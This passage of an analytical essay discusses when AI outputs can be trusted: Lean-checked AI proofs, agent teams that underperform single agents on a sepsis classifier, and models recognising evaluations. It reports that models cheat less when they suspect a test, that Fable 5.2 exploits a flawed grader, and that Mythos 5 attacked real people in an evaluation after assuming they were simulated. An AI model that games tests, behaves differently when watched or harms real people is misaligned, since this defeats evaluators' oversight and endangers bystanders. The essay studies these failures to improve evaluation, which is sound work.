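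Proof-checking software such as Lean largely avoids this problem. A person writes the statement and definitions in a formal language, or has an AI do it, and Lean checks that every step of the proof follows from the rules of logic. It doesn't miss an occasional error through tiredness, as a human referee might. A wrong proof would pass only if the checker itself had a fault, and mathematicians can guard against that by checking the same proof with separate software.

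On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a Lean version. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to approximate the answer even slightly better than a standard method does. A fast way to solve an NP-hard problem would also solve a huge range of other problems that most computer scientists think have no fast solution. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof was one of 372 results released that day, and that almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs.

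Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years working towards a proof. She called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", and complained that it used earlier work without explaining why that work applied. If people had to understand the proof to be justified in believing the theorem, hardly anyone would have been justified that week. A reliabilist can say that the Lean check was enough to justify their belief.

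The check differs from most of the evidence in computational reliabilism. Durán mentions formal verification as one way to make an algorithm more reliable, and says no single indicator guarantees reliability for all algorithms. But Lean verifies the proof, not the algorithm that produced it, so the model's training data, test scores and other outputs hardly matter. Checking the output also partly meets Koskinen's demand for a public justification, since anyone with the file and a suitable computer can repeat the check.

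A formal proof may be too long for a person to read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The Lean code is 17.4 million lines long, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days.

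### What the checker leaves open

Lean can establish that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement means what people intended. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 in the natural numbers, which can't be negative, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning. A Lean file could also include the hard part of the result as an extra assumption.

In Ratti and Zuchowski's terms, the effect function is to prove a formal statement, and the purpose function is to settle the question mathematicians asked. If there were a 2% chance that the formal statement mistranslated the question, a proof that was otherwise 99.8% likely to be correct would have about a 97.8% chance of settling it, and nearly all the remaining doubt would be about the translation.

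To check this, people usually need to read only the statement, its definitions and the list of assumptions, which can be much shorter than the proof. This check is easier for a famous conjecture than for a piece of software. A program can provably meet its specification and still do something its users didn't want, because nobody thought to rule it out.

Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. Moshkovitz says the proof uses a strange new code with a recursive construction, and thinks there may be another proof based on a more natural code. Such a proof might be much easier to apply to other problems, though it wouldn't make the theorem more certain.

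Most uses of language models have no checker comparable to Lean. Some of OpenAI's 372 results came without a Lean version, so readers needed other grounds for believing them. A program can check whether the doses in a discharge letter match the prescription list, but not whether the letter omits a fact the family doctor needs. The calculation still applies to letters if the hospital can estimate b and f, but f may be closer to 5% than 0.1%, and it may be hard to measure.

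### Good agents in a bad team

A checker makes the whole system more reliable than one of its parts, but combining agents can make the whole less reliable than each part. If nine agents each do their part correctly 99% of the time, their errors are independent, and the result works only if every part is right, then it will work about 91% of the time.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a classifier that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In some runs, one agent did all the work. In others, a project manager divided it among eight coders, all using the same model. The agents had 400 synthetic patient records to work with, and the researchers tested the classifier on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis.

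The agents were instructed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. No classifier could meet both goals, because the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, at most half the number who had sepsis.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' classifiers had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than those built by one agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. A good result from one agent would have badly misled a hospital that wanted to catch sepsis, though the teams' code was not necessarily worse, since a classifier that catches less sepsis also saves money.

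Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem for somebody else. The teams tested the finished classifier less often, noticed fewer harmful results, and were less likely to fix those they noticed. Across all five models, agents working alone outscored teams by about 24 points, but the difference fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The evidence is imperfect because the language model that labelled the behaviours had been told how each run turned out, though it had to support its labels with quotations.

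Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were prompted to consider the safety of the whole system, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was to give one coder responsibility for safety, with permission to change any file, and to have the project manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

The gap was also hard to predict. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. The study covered only Anthropic's models, so the pattern may differ for other companies' models. But a developer who replaces one agent with a team should treat the team as a new system, even if the model, task and data are the same.

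### When a model can tell that it is being tested

All these measurements assume that a system behaves in use roughly as it does in tests. A sepsis model gets the same kind of input in both, and that input may contain nothing to indicate whether a patient's care depends on the result. But a language model can often find clues in the prompt, the files or the task about whether it is being tested.

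The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

To see how this could affect a reliability estimate, suppose a model treats a share a of test cases and a share u of real cases as tests. It fails at a rate q when it treats a case as a test and r when it doesn't. If the cases are otherwise alike, the failure rate in use minus the failure rate in testing is

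(a − u)(r − q)

For example, let a be 90%, u 10%, q 5% and r 30%. The model would fail 7.5% of the time in testing and 27.5% of the time in use. A bigger test wouldn't reveal this gap, because every case in it would still be a test. The COVID-19 X-rays had a similar problem, since the source of an image always went with its label.

The gap disappears if r equals q, so that the model behaves the same way whatever it thinks is happening, or if a equals u, so that it is equally suspicious in both settings. AISI's 96% is some evidence that a can be high, though a model can consider whether it is being tested and decide that it isn't. The figure comes from one test of one model and doesn't measure u or whether the model's behaviour changed. It means that testers can't simply assume their results carry over to real use, but it doesn't show that the results were wrong.

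cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes a similar distinction between awareness and its effects. Anthropic's own audit linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

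A small experiment in peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect more directly by giving Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. If testers used an environment as recognisable as the one with the extra line, and users didn't, testers would see cheating at only about a fifth of the rate that users did. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a more ordinary task with a flawed grader, so it doesn't behave well in every test.

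Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task during a cybersecurity evaluation. When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on bad grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

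In cases like this, q may be higher than r, and testing could make a model look worse than it would be in use. But testers shouldn't dismiss the bad behaviour for that reason, because a model that mistakes real people for part of a test can do real damage. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

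A hospital testing discharge letters can reduce the problem with a silent trial, in which the product gets real records in exactly the form it will receive in use. This is harder with an agent that sends messages or changes files, because its next action depends on how people and other software respond. If the testers simulate those responses, the agent may be able to tell that it is being tested. They could instead let the agent do real work while a person approves every action, but an agent that can tell somebody is checking may behave differently once the approvals stop, so the hospital would still need to examine samples of the agent's unsupervised work.
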